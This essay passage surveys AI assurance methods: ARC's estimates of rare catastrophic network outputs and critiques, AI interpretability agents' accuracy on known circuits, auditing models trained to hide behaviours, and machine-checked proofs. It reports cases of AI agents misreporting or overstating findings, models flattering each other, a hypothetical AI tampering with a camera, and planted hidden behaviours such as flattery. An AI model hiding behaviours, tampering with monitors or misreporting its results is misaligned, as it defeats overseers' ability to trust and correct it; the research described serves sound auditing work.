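Wu and colleagues tried a simple version of this on random networks, estimating how often an output exceeds a threshold. They allowed about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, which makes sampling useless for events much rarer than 1 in 5,695. Their method's error was under 30 percent for events a hundred times rarer than that. It kept beating every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

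Training on such estimates could also produce safer models. Ordinary training can't teach a model to avoid a dangerous event that never occurs during training, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training against an estimate could still penalise that event. So far ARC has only used this method to train a very small network to imitate another, and it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

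The matching sampling principle would not be enough for this purpose even if it were true. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and the estimator may use as much computation as N runs of the network. For a single question, the principle allows a squared error of about p/N. An estimator that always returned zero would have a squared error of p², which is smaller than p/N whenever p is below 1/N. It would therefore satisfy the principle for a one-in-a-trillion catastrophe and a million runs. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones, but the principle does not imply this.

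### What the estimate would rest on

Unlike a proof checker or the programs behind compact proofs, an estimator has no protection against a false or incomplete explanation. If all three conditions in the example were triggered by an unnoticed common cause, such as a phrase that appears in one input in a million, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

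ARC does not require the estimator to verify the explanation either, partly because some true explanations have no short verification. For example, if training tried many candidate networks and kept an unusually unlucky one, an algorithm that tracked training could record this but could not briefly prove it from the weights. Verification would also multiply the estimator's running time by a factor as large as the number of weights, which ARC considers too large an increase.

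Trust would instead rest on the algorithm that produces explanations. If someone proved the second version of the principle for some kind of network, the estimates would be accurate on average over the randomness of training. That would be valuable, but a developer deploys one particular network, and estimates that are accurate on average could still be badly wrong for a few networks.

Researchers can check estimates against sampling when the events are common enough, as Wu and colleagues did using about 17 billion runs per network. They cannot do this for an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so confidence in that estimate would have to come from the estimator's record on more common events. Training a network to lower the estimate adds another risk, because it can favour changes that make the estimator wrong. Winer therefore says that the estimator has to be adversarially robust, and ARC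 does not have such an estimator for trained networks.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 after becoming very sceptical of the plan, and then wrote three critical posts. *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025) recommends them.

The first objection is that adequate explanations may not exist or may be too hard to find. ARC assumes that every surprising mathematical fact has a reasonably short explanation, even if its proof is very long. Matolcsi doubts this and cites the Hadamard conjecture, which is about grids of +1s and −1s. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers could find no simple argument for it. No one has created a general formal language for heuristic arguments either.

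Matolcsi worries most about facts that a network picked up from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and no analysis of its weights can explain those events. An explanation therefore has to assume some regularities. But if it also assumes that "the model behaves well when asked to", it provides no assurance. It is unclear which regularities an explanation can safely assume. A search for explanations could also waste effort on the wrong things. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, the best explanation of both is gravity, which the model may never have inferred.

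ARC's answer became clearer in 2026. It now aims to explain everything the network computes and to accept only facts about the data as basic facts, preferring simple ones, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should not accept it as a basic fact. Winer adds that learning about the data from samples is safe because nothing has shaped the world's data to fool people, as training may have done to a model's weights. This distinction between the data and the model is reasonable, though Winer's argument is weaker for training data that comes from other AI models, as some now does. Winer concedes that ARC has spent very little time on real data. The answer also makes the first objection more pressing, since ARC now has to explain all of a network's computation and cannot yet do so for a network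 with 432 weights.

Another objection is that mechanistic anomaly detection, a second use ARC has in mind for explanations, could raise too many false alarms. The detector is meant to raise an alarm when a model gets a good result for an unusual reason. In ARC's standard example, an AI guards a diamond, and a camera shows that the diamond is still there. Normally this is because the diamond is in the vault, but one day it might be because the AI has tampered with the camera. A new lock on the vault would also change the mechanism behind the picture, and people would soon ignore a detector that reacted to every harmless change. ARC has no worked-out answer. Winer writes that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, and ARC has mostly put it aside.

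Finally, the estimator can be too inaccurate to detect a very small probability. If its estimates are typically off by one in a million, they can't distinguish a catastrophe with a probability of one in a billion from one that never happens. In random networks, the errors shrank along with the probabilities over a considerable range, which is encouraging, but no one knows whether they would in a trained network.

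Matolcsi puts the chance that the full plan will work at about zero, and reported that people at ARC usually said 10 to 20 percent. Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead ARC, thinks it has about a 10 percent chance of working before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete.

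## AI agents as readers of neural networks

AI interpretability agents already write reports about networks with billions of weights, although ARC cannot yet explain a trained network with 432. They can do this because they report only what their experiments suggest and don't try to account for everything the network computes.

Researchers gradually handed the work of interpreting neural networks to AI systems. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had a language model label individual neurons based on the texts that activated them. A year later, Rott Shaham and colleagues presented MAIA, an agent that designed its own experiments and used the results to revise its hypotheses.

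### One attention head, step by step

Haklay and colleagues published part of their agent's work on head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. This head belongs to the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit's discoverers call the head a name mover because it copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence.

The agent began by observing the head's behavior. In the three sentences the agent cited, the head put 81 to 87 percent of its attention at the final "to" on the person who was not giving anything. Another tool, which translates a component's output into the words that output makes more likely, showed the head promoting that person's name, often with a probability above 0.9.

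The agent then wrote five hypotheses that fitted these results. For example, the head might pick out the recipient of a gift, or anyone who isn't doing the action, whatever the verb. It might also just pick out the first name in a phrase like "Mary and John".

To choose between them, the agent varied the sentences by trying other verbs ("Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to"), reversing the order of the names and adding a third person. It also used activation patching, replacing the head's output with its output on a different sentence. It found that the head responded to people but not to companies, and that disabling the head lowered the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16.

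The final report says that after an action verb and "to", the head identifies a person who is not acting and makes that person's name more likely as the next word. This description is more informative than "name mover" and mostly agrees with the published account. But it attributes identifying that person to this head, whereas in the published account four earlier heads do much of this by steering the name movers away from the repeated name. An agent that studies one head at a time can easily miss that several heads share a task. The report also says that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", a claim that no experiment had tested.

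### Comparing agents with published research

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six published circuit analyses, whose circuits ranged from 8 heads in GPT-2 Small to 64 in LLaMA-7B. A judge model, GPT-5, checked whether each of the agent's descriptions matched one in the original paper. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component.

As a baseline, the researchers ran a fixed set of experiments and had the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, interpret the results in a single pass. Both methods came fairly close to the published descriptions, but overall the agent did no better than the baseline. Either the agent gained nothing from designing its own experiments, or the test could not measure the benefit. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to doubt the test.

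Some of Claude's answers may have come from memory. When asked about the GPT-2 circuit without any experiments, both Claude and GPT-5, the judge, listed the heads and their functions. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the circuit and usually avoided the original paper's terms, so a reader of its reports would not have noticed that it could recall the circuit.

Claude could also guess how a circuit works. One of the six circuits completes texts like "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q... Box F contains the", a task that can be done in only a few sensible ways. Claude said it did not recognise this circuit, but without running anything it described an algorithm much like the published one.

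To find out how much the experiments mattered, the researchers mixed the experimental results with scrambled versions. Claude's accuracy on the GPT-2 circuit fell substantially once more than 70 percent of the mixture was scrambled, so Claude was using the evidence. With less scrambling, its accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have been able to interpret the results despite the noise, or it may have filled in missing information from memory.

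Some of the published answers were doubtful, like the "previous-token" label that fitted its head in only 42 percent of cases. In the box circuit, the original researchers had labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", which are supposed to find the right object and pass it on. In a test of 500 examples, one of these heads attended most to the right object only 17 percent of the time, and its output favoured a wrong object 66 percent of the time. An agent that described this head accurately would lose marks for contradicting the published label.

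### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged. They make two separate exchanges, one of the weights that determine where a head attends and one of the weights that determine what it passes on. The distance between two heads is

distance = ½ (√D_where + √D_what),

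where each D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's predictions move after the exchange.

The agent sorts heads into groups by function. In a good grouping, each head should be closer to its own group than to any other. If a is a head's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, the head's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. For instance, if a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, the score is 0.5. The table gives the average scores.

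| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Recipient's name, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were better than random ones and usually worse than the published ones. But the test scores only the grouping, so an agent that groups the heads correctly can still get a perfect score if it describes them all wrongly. Heads in different layers might also do the same job on differently encoded inputs, in which case exchanging them would wrongly suggest that they do different jobs. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

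### Circuits with known answers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided doubtful and memorised answers by using networks whose workings are known in advance. Earlier researchers had translated short programs into small transformers, then retrained the transformers so that their weights looked more natural while each component kept its role. The study used 84 of these circuits, with 163 components.

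One network takes a row of letters and, for each position, returns the fraction of letters so far that are x. For c, x, a it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3. A component in the first layer marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks.

The agent explained the first component correctly. It saw that the component's output for x was very different from its output for any other letter, guessed that the component detects x, and tested this by swapping the outputs for an x and a c. The swap had nearly the same effect as changing the letter itself.

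The agent correctly said that the attention head computes the running fraction of x's, but wrongly said that it attends mostly to the x's. The head attends evenly to all the letters so far. If there were three letters and only the second was an x, giving the x 80 percent of the attention and the other two letters 10 percent each would make the average of 0, 1 and 0 come out as 0.8 instead of 1/3. One proposed test was to disable the head and see whether the fraction went wrong, but that would happen whether the head attended evenly or mostly to the x's.

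The agent had to label each component with one of five roles, describe it, and say what task the whole network performs. Two judge models scored the component descriptions and the task answers, and the lower score counted.

| Model behind the agent | Role labels | Descriptions | Tasks | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
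| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that always chose the commonest label would score 0.44.

Most failures came in the validation stage. The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fit their observations, but planned tests that covered only part of the hypothesis or wrote code that crashed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half its code failed to run. After three unsuccessful hypotheses, the agent moved on and kept the latest one as a tentative explanation, so the final answers included some untested guesses.

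Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without prescribing any steps. It intervened on the network in 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other four worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. Its score for identifying tasks matched the structured agent's, and someone who saw only the answers could not tell which ones came from examining the network's internals.

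A more realistic test used a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, first guessed that one attention head was the main carrier of the third number, but disabling the head changed nothing. It then proposed that the head was a backup and disabled it together with two stronger heads, and accuracy fell further. If the agent had stopped after the first experiment, it might have dismissed the head as irrelevant.

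Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions of this circuit's ten components correct and two partly correct. Gemini, which scored best on the small artificial networks, got seven of the ten wrong, often because it mistook a signal that merely accompanied the answer for one that caused it. Ten components is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to choose an agent by its score on artificial networks.

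Running the agents costs $0.40 to $1.76 per small circuit with the three commercial models, so they could suggest explanations for many circuits that nobody would otherwise study. Khan and colleagues recommend using them as assistants whose failed experiments stay visible to human reviewers.

### Results with newer models

Newer models have since surpassed those used in both studies. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked from a list of 131,072 features of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. The list came from a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that breaks a model's activity into features. For each of 20 concepts, such as text in Portuguese, the agent had to find the feature that best represented it.

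The features chosen by the best agents were nearly as good as the human-selected reference features at telling texts with the concept from texts without it, scoring 92.91 against 98.92. They did much worse when the researchers strengthened them to see whether the model would then express the concept, for example by answering in Portuguese. The top agent score on this test was 31.47, against 57.75 for the reference features. Overall, the best agent scored 65.82 and the reference features 85.56.

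Some of the experiments were very good. Claude Opus 5 suspected that a candidate feature for cats was only detecting the letters "cat", so it tried the phrase "Copycat killer", got a stronger response than from text about real cats, and rejected the feature. But when the same model searched for a Portuguese feature, it wrote suitable comparison texts, measured a response of 3.81 to Portuguese and 4.50 to English, and submitted the feature anyway. GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that responded strongly to a medical history with no symptoms in it, and called that response negligible in its report. A reader who saw only these two conclusions would have been misled, although the measurements that contradicted them were available to check.

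In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks as text, mostly without letting it run them. It recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. In all 15 attempts on small language models, its answer included the attention head that copies earlier text. But it also answered "English" all 15 times when asked what language the models had learned, although one of the three was trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin letters. Newer models still present guesses as findings when they lack evidence.

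### How a report differs from a certificate

Unlike a proof checker's verdict, an agent's is not guaranteed to be sound, and it becomes less reliable as the explanation grows. Suppose an agent labels each component correctly 79 percent of the time, the best rate in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and its errors are independent. It would label all 18 heads of the GPT-2 circuit correctly about 1.4 percent of the time.

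An agent's errors may also not be independent of the errors of the model it studies. Lean's checkers can fail together because they share code and rules, but an agent and the model it examines may share most of their training data, or even be versions of the same model. Suppose both have learned from the same mistaken web pages that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy. The agent might find the component that stores this claim and report that the component recalls correct medical facts. Using an agent from another company may not help much, since Claude and GPT-5 had both memorised the same circuit. An agent might also misreport what it found.

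Translating a certificate into ordinary language weakens it too. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026), one network explains a certificate in words, a second reconstructs the certificate from that explanation, and a program verifies the result. The explanations passed in 90 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the best combination of general language models. Someone who reads only the explanation relies on the translation being accurate, even if the certificate is perfect.

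### Claims that a program can test

An agent's report would be easier to trust if a program could test its claims. The label "previous-token head" is nearly a testable claim, because it amounts to a one-line program that predicts where the head will attend. Running that program on ordinary text showed that the label was inaccurate.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write short Python programs that predict where an attention head attends from the text alone. Fewer than 1,000 programs covered the heads of three language models, and in the best case the typical overlap between predicted and actual attention was 70 percent. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by about 16 percent in the best case. People can read the programs and measure how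 well they fit.

*BlockCert* (2025) borrows from proof-carrying code. Each piece extracted from a transformer comes with a certificate that records what was extracted and how closely it matches the original on particular data. Outsiders can recheck the certificate automatically, but the measured match covers only the inputs tested. Covering every input in a region would require a neural network verifier, which Hadad and colleagues used to certify circuits in small networks.

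Agents can already produce proofs about network designs. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol worked for about nine and a half hours on how many attention heads a one-layer transformer needs for various tasks. One of its theorems, later checked in Lean, is that such a network needs exactly n heads to tell whether the number of 1s among n bits is odd or even. If an agent reported that a single head in such a network did this for ten bits, the theorem would refute that report. But the theorem applies to every network of that design, so it cannot show what a particular trained network does. People also put considerable effort into defining the question, and they reviewed the resulting theorems.

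The most useful parts of a report are often too imprecise for a program to test. For example, a program can measure how often head 9 attends to the recipient's name in a set of labelled sentences, but whether the head "identifies recipients" depends on what people mean by the phrase.

### Testing agents on planted answers

Developers can also estimate how often an agent is wrong by giving it networks in which they have planted something for it to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues did this with a large language model in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

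The agent found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had another model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that read the model's internal activity did less well than the best prompting tools. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence, but the agent ignored it or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, also finds that current tools for reading internal activity give agents no clear gains. An agent with access to a network's internals may therefore succeed mainly because it asks good questions.

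The result also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but gave much smaller gains on models that had learned from example conversations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally.

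*Pando* (2026) plants simple decision rules in networks, so the correct answers are known exactly, though the setting is less realistic. It argues that a method that struggles in such an easy setting is unlikely to work in a harder one. This is a good reason to reject an agent that fails the test, but passing is weaker evidence that an agent will work in harder settings, as Gemini's results on the two kinds of circuit suggest.

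### Agents that try to refute each other

A developer could also have one agent explain a network and another try to prove the explanation wrong. There is little direct evidence on whether this works, because the interpretability studies above mostly tested one agent at a time. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) reports that in debates on other subjects, models told only to reason well often flatter one another and settle on the same answer, so it instructs critics to look for flaws instead of asking them whether they agree. Somebody still has to decide which agent is right. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), where one agent attacks another's scientific hypothesis, the judge model rates only whether the reply addresses the criticism.

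Disputes about neural networks have an advantage because the critic can produce an experiment. If an agent claims that an attention head always attends to the previous token, a critic can refute the claim with one sentence where it doesn't, and anyone can verify this by running the network on that sentence. A successful refutation is therefore a certificate that a program can check, even though a program could not check the original explanation.

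A failed attempt at refutation is much weaker evidence than a successful one. An agent that tries 500 random codes will probably miss all 40 exceptions in the dose table. Ten independent critics trying 500 more each would have about an 18 percent chance of finding one. If they all test the kinds of code that a language model tends to pick, and the exceptions lie elsewhere, adding more critics will not help.

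## What human readers provide that a checker does not

A critic searching for counterexamples and a proof checker both test whether an explanation is correct. In the 1970s, mathematicians and philosophers began to argue about what else people lose when nobody can read a proof, and most of their arguments also apply to AI.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They listed more than 1,400 arrangements of regions and showed that any smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of them. They then used the computer to show that no such map can contain any of these arrangements, because replacing one with something simpler would give a smaller map that also needs five colours. No person could have done the computer's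 part by hand, and Appel and Haken reported that many mathematicians were "rather dismayed".

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read and follow all of it. He imagined a Martian genius, Simon, whose colleagues trust him so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in their proofs. People have better reasons to trust a computer than to trust Simon, but these reasons are evidence about how machines behave, as in an experiment. Philosophers went on to debate whether the computer's work was a proof or an experiment (Secco and Pereira, 2017).

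In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four color theorem's proof that the kernel of the proof assistant Coq checked. This answered most doubts about the original programs, but people still can't survey the whole proof themselves, and trust in it depends on a machine working correctly. Long human proofs have a similar weakness, because a reader who reaches page 1,000 relies on having understood page 10.

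### Proof as a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that a proof is a message, and that a theorem becomes believable by surviving as mathematicians explain it to colleagues, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere. Careful reading alone may not be enough to expose an error. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for 11 years before somebody found the flaw. American and Japanese topologists once reached contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a flaw in the other's. When a third group's result favoured the Americans, nobody had yet located the mistake.

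"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) predicted that program verification would fail because nobody would want to read, discuss or reuse proofs that programs are correct. It argued that people could only believe such proofs blindly or not at all.

Verified compilers and the 2026 proofs about software libraries show that this prediction was too pessimistic. The proof checker can go through the social process instead of each proof. Hundreds of people can study its small kernel, attack it and write rivals to it, and every proof the kernel accepts then benefits from their work. Leslie Lamport, who replied to the paper at the time, writes in *Letter to the Editor* that its observations are excellent but its conclusions are wrong. The paper's complaint that real programs have complicated, changing specifications has held up much better.

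Lipton later gave a social reason for believing Appel and Haken. In *the four color theorem* (2009), he wrote that he had no first-hand knowledge of whether their proof was correct, but that he knew Appel's son well. The son, Andrew Appel, led the work on foundational proof-carrying code.

### Understanding as the aim

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston attributed the four-colour controversy, which he thought had little to do with doubt, to people wanting to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem is true. He compared it to printing out the first 10,000 primes and discovering that a list of answers wasn't what you wanted. People can also understand the same concept in different ways. They can think of a derivative as a slope, a speed or the best straight-line approximation to a curve, but much of the difference disappears in the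 formal definition.

Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had prompted Thurston's essay, replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that someone with Thurston's extraordinary ability should be careful about generalising from his own experience to others' needs. Hales, whose own proof of the Kepler conjecture had needed a computer, values mathematics mainly for its reliability in support of science and civilisation. An engineer may only need a theorem to be true, but a mathematician who wants to prove the next theorem usually needs the idea behind it, and may wait a long time for that idea. Mathematicians gained important new insights into graphs from a proof of the four-colour theorem that appeared half a century after the first, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026).

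### What referees miss

The case for human reading is weaker if it assumes that people have been reading carefully. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) collects evidence that they often have not. The mathematician Nathanson thought that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Vladimir Voevodsky found errors in his own work years after publication and concluded that nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments. The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture were only "99% certain" it was correct and could not check all the computations, though a formal proof later verified them.

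Long before AI, mathematics also relied on results that no single person had surveyed. In 1983, mathematicians announced that they had finished proving the theorem that lists the finite simple groups. One part was missing until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in more than 1,200 pages. The proof spans hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and no referee ever read all of it.

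Referees sometimes find important errors. Nick Katz's questions exposed the gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although few papers get readers that good or that motivated. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had a more ordinary experience when a reviewer of a paper about magic squares declined to search it for the mistake it probably contained and suggested formalising it in Lean. Formalising it forced Fukui to state a claim that the paper had assumed without proof.

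In November 2026, on the day that Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove the same result. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that one expert had been reading the draft for months, but people using AI models reported problems within about eight hours. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes how about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and found that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. The machines were much faster, but they could find that step because Masullo had written an argument for them to examine.

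### What people learned from the Riemann proof

Alpöge's proof was the opposite case, with a certified result and no written argument. He published a four-page note and the Lean code, and acknowledged that he had not mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, observed that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the proof from beginning to end. There was also talk of an unpublished 250,000-page prose version, but Adrien (2026), in *Hypothèse de Riemann*, reported that Alpöge admitted joking about the length.

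Volunteers could still learn a good deal from the code. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument needs only 6.6 percent of it, and that the rest builds the tools for that argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the proof into 14 components and explains the route. The proof first establishes an upper limit on a weighted sum over primes, in ranges of numbers as far out as one likes. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would contradict that limit, so none exist there, and the function's symmetry rules out zeros to the left. A mathematician can follow this outline fairly easily, but it is harder to understand why the limit holds, because that depends on long chains of specialised constructions.

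Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof in two editions. Jay gives their sizes:

| Version | Lines of code | Files | Help for readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4 million | about 175,000 | Almost no comments |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 801 | Extensive notes and a guide |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 792 | Some comments |

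At one minute per line, one person working full-time would need about 140 years to read the original and about 32 weeks to read the compact edition. Volunteers had tried to shorten the original by automatically deleting unused code, but they removed only about 8 percent, and the result never compiled. The compact edition builds in an hour or two on a computer with 12 cores, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud server. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six kernels accepted the compact edition.

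Explanations soon appeared too. Rubinstein posted a 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, that derives the hypothesis from thirteen others, none of which it proves outright. McBurnett lists a 45-page outline of the shorter proof, a 73-page account that marks the steps it does not prove, and an extension of the method to other number systems, which still depends on three published theorems. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

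An unreadable proof can therefore be a good starting point for understanding. Because the result was already certain, people could study the argument without worrying that it might be wrong. But making it readable took a second round of work, and the explanations were still incomplete. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, had proposed in August that mathematicians should regard a proof nobody can properly explain as incomplete, even if a machine has verified it. He also found that AI-written mathematics often spends too long on trivial steps and too little time on the interesting ones. A human author's awkward passages at least show readers where the difficulty was.

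### Formalising everything in haste

Hales mentions the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, launched in September 2026, which aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, share the goal but object to the hurry. They argue that a formal proof of a theorem nobody doubted is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics. Earlier in the year, a company called Math, Inc. used AI to formalise a result about packing spheres in eight dimensions that another team was already working on. The team found that cleaning up the company's code was more trouble than starting again, so it threw the code away. Avigad and colleagues consider a bad formalisation worse than none, and fear that many libraries like the company's would waste money and discourage people from doing the work properly.

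In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes having AI quickly formalise parts of long papers as checkpoints, which lets him take more risks with the rest. He agrees that people gain a deeper understanding by formalising carefully, but he doesn't need that understanding every time he wants to know whether a step is right.

The objection to haste applies only partly to AI assurance. Claims about neural networks are usually in doubt, so a correct but ugly proof of one is more useful than another proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has already been proved. Developers may also replace the network within months, after which nobody will need to build on the old proof. But many proofs would share the same definitions of safety, so those definitions deserve the slow treatment that Avigad and colleagues recommend.

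### What "accepted" leaves undone

A reader who understands why a system stays within a limit can predict when it might not. In the earlier example, a line of ordinary code caps a neural network's doses at 50 milligrams. A checker's verdict confirms the limit, and an AI-written summary might add that the proof relies only on that line. The pharmacist then knows that the limit will fail if someone removes the line, and that the proof is no evidence that the network's doses are sensible. Anyone can confirm the summary by looking at the code. But if the proof is a list of 50,000 separate cases, there may be no general idea to summarise, and a fluent paragraph about how the network "recognises fragile patients" would be made up.

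**Repair.** Repair may require the least human understanding, because an AI agent can change a program and resubmit it until the checker accepts it, much as Claude did when it fixed bugs in software libraries in order to prove them safe. But a repair can satisfy the statement being proved and still leave the program useless. For example, a device that gives every patient no drug respects the 50-milligram limit. Someone has to notice what the statement omits, and a summary of the proof may not help, because the proof omits it too.

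**Accountability.** The person who approves a system can learn about it from a summary, but is still accountable for the decision. Tao suggests that mathematicians should publish a result only if they could give a clear, expert talk about it. Barrett and colleagues propose similar tests for people who approve AI systems. A hospital director who could only repeat the summary would probably fail them.

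### Tying a summary to its proof

An AI-written summary of a checked proof is itself unchecked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show how easily a written argument and its checked version can differ. They gave a chatbot a false proof of the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression is 1 and this product is −1. Asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

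Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest result in the Lean code requires five, so it is weaker. They argue that the Lean code can establish the final theorem without supporting every step of the paper, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

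A better summary would consist of intermediate claims, each with its own formal statement. A program could then check that the proof establishes every claim and that the conclusion follows from them. Naskręcki's atlas does some of this. It links each step to particular lines of code, and kernels have separately checked that the limit on the sum over primes implies the Riemann hypothesis. People would still have to compare the formal claims with the words beside them, but that is far less work than reading the proof. Even an accurate summary could leave out the assumption that the reader most needed to know.

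### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires explanations for people. Under Article 13, providers of high-risk AI systems must make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be clear and comprehensible and cover the system's capabilities and limitations. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limitations, notice when it malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them, such as a refusal of credit based on a high-risk system's output. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

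Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems that the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and the later one is for AI in certain regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which was also postponed, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

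A certificate could support some of what a provider tells users under Article 13, such as that small input errors cannot change the output by more than a stated amount. It could not replace the instructions, and it would do little for Article 14, which concerns what people can understand and do. A bare certificate would almost certainly not satisfy Article 86. In a 2025 case about automated credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that, under data protection law, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

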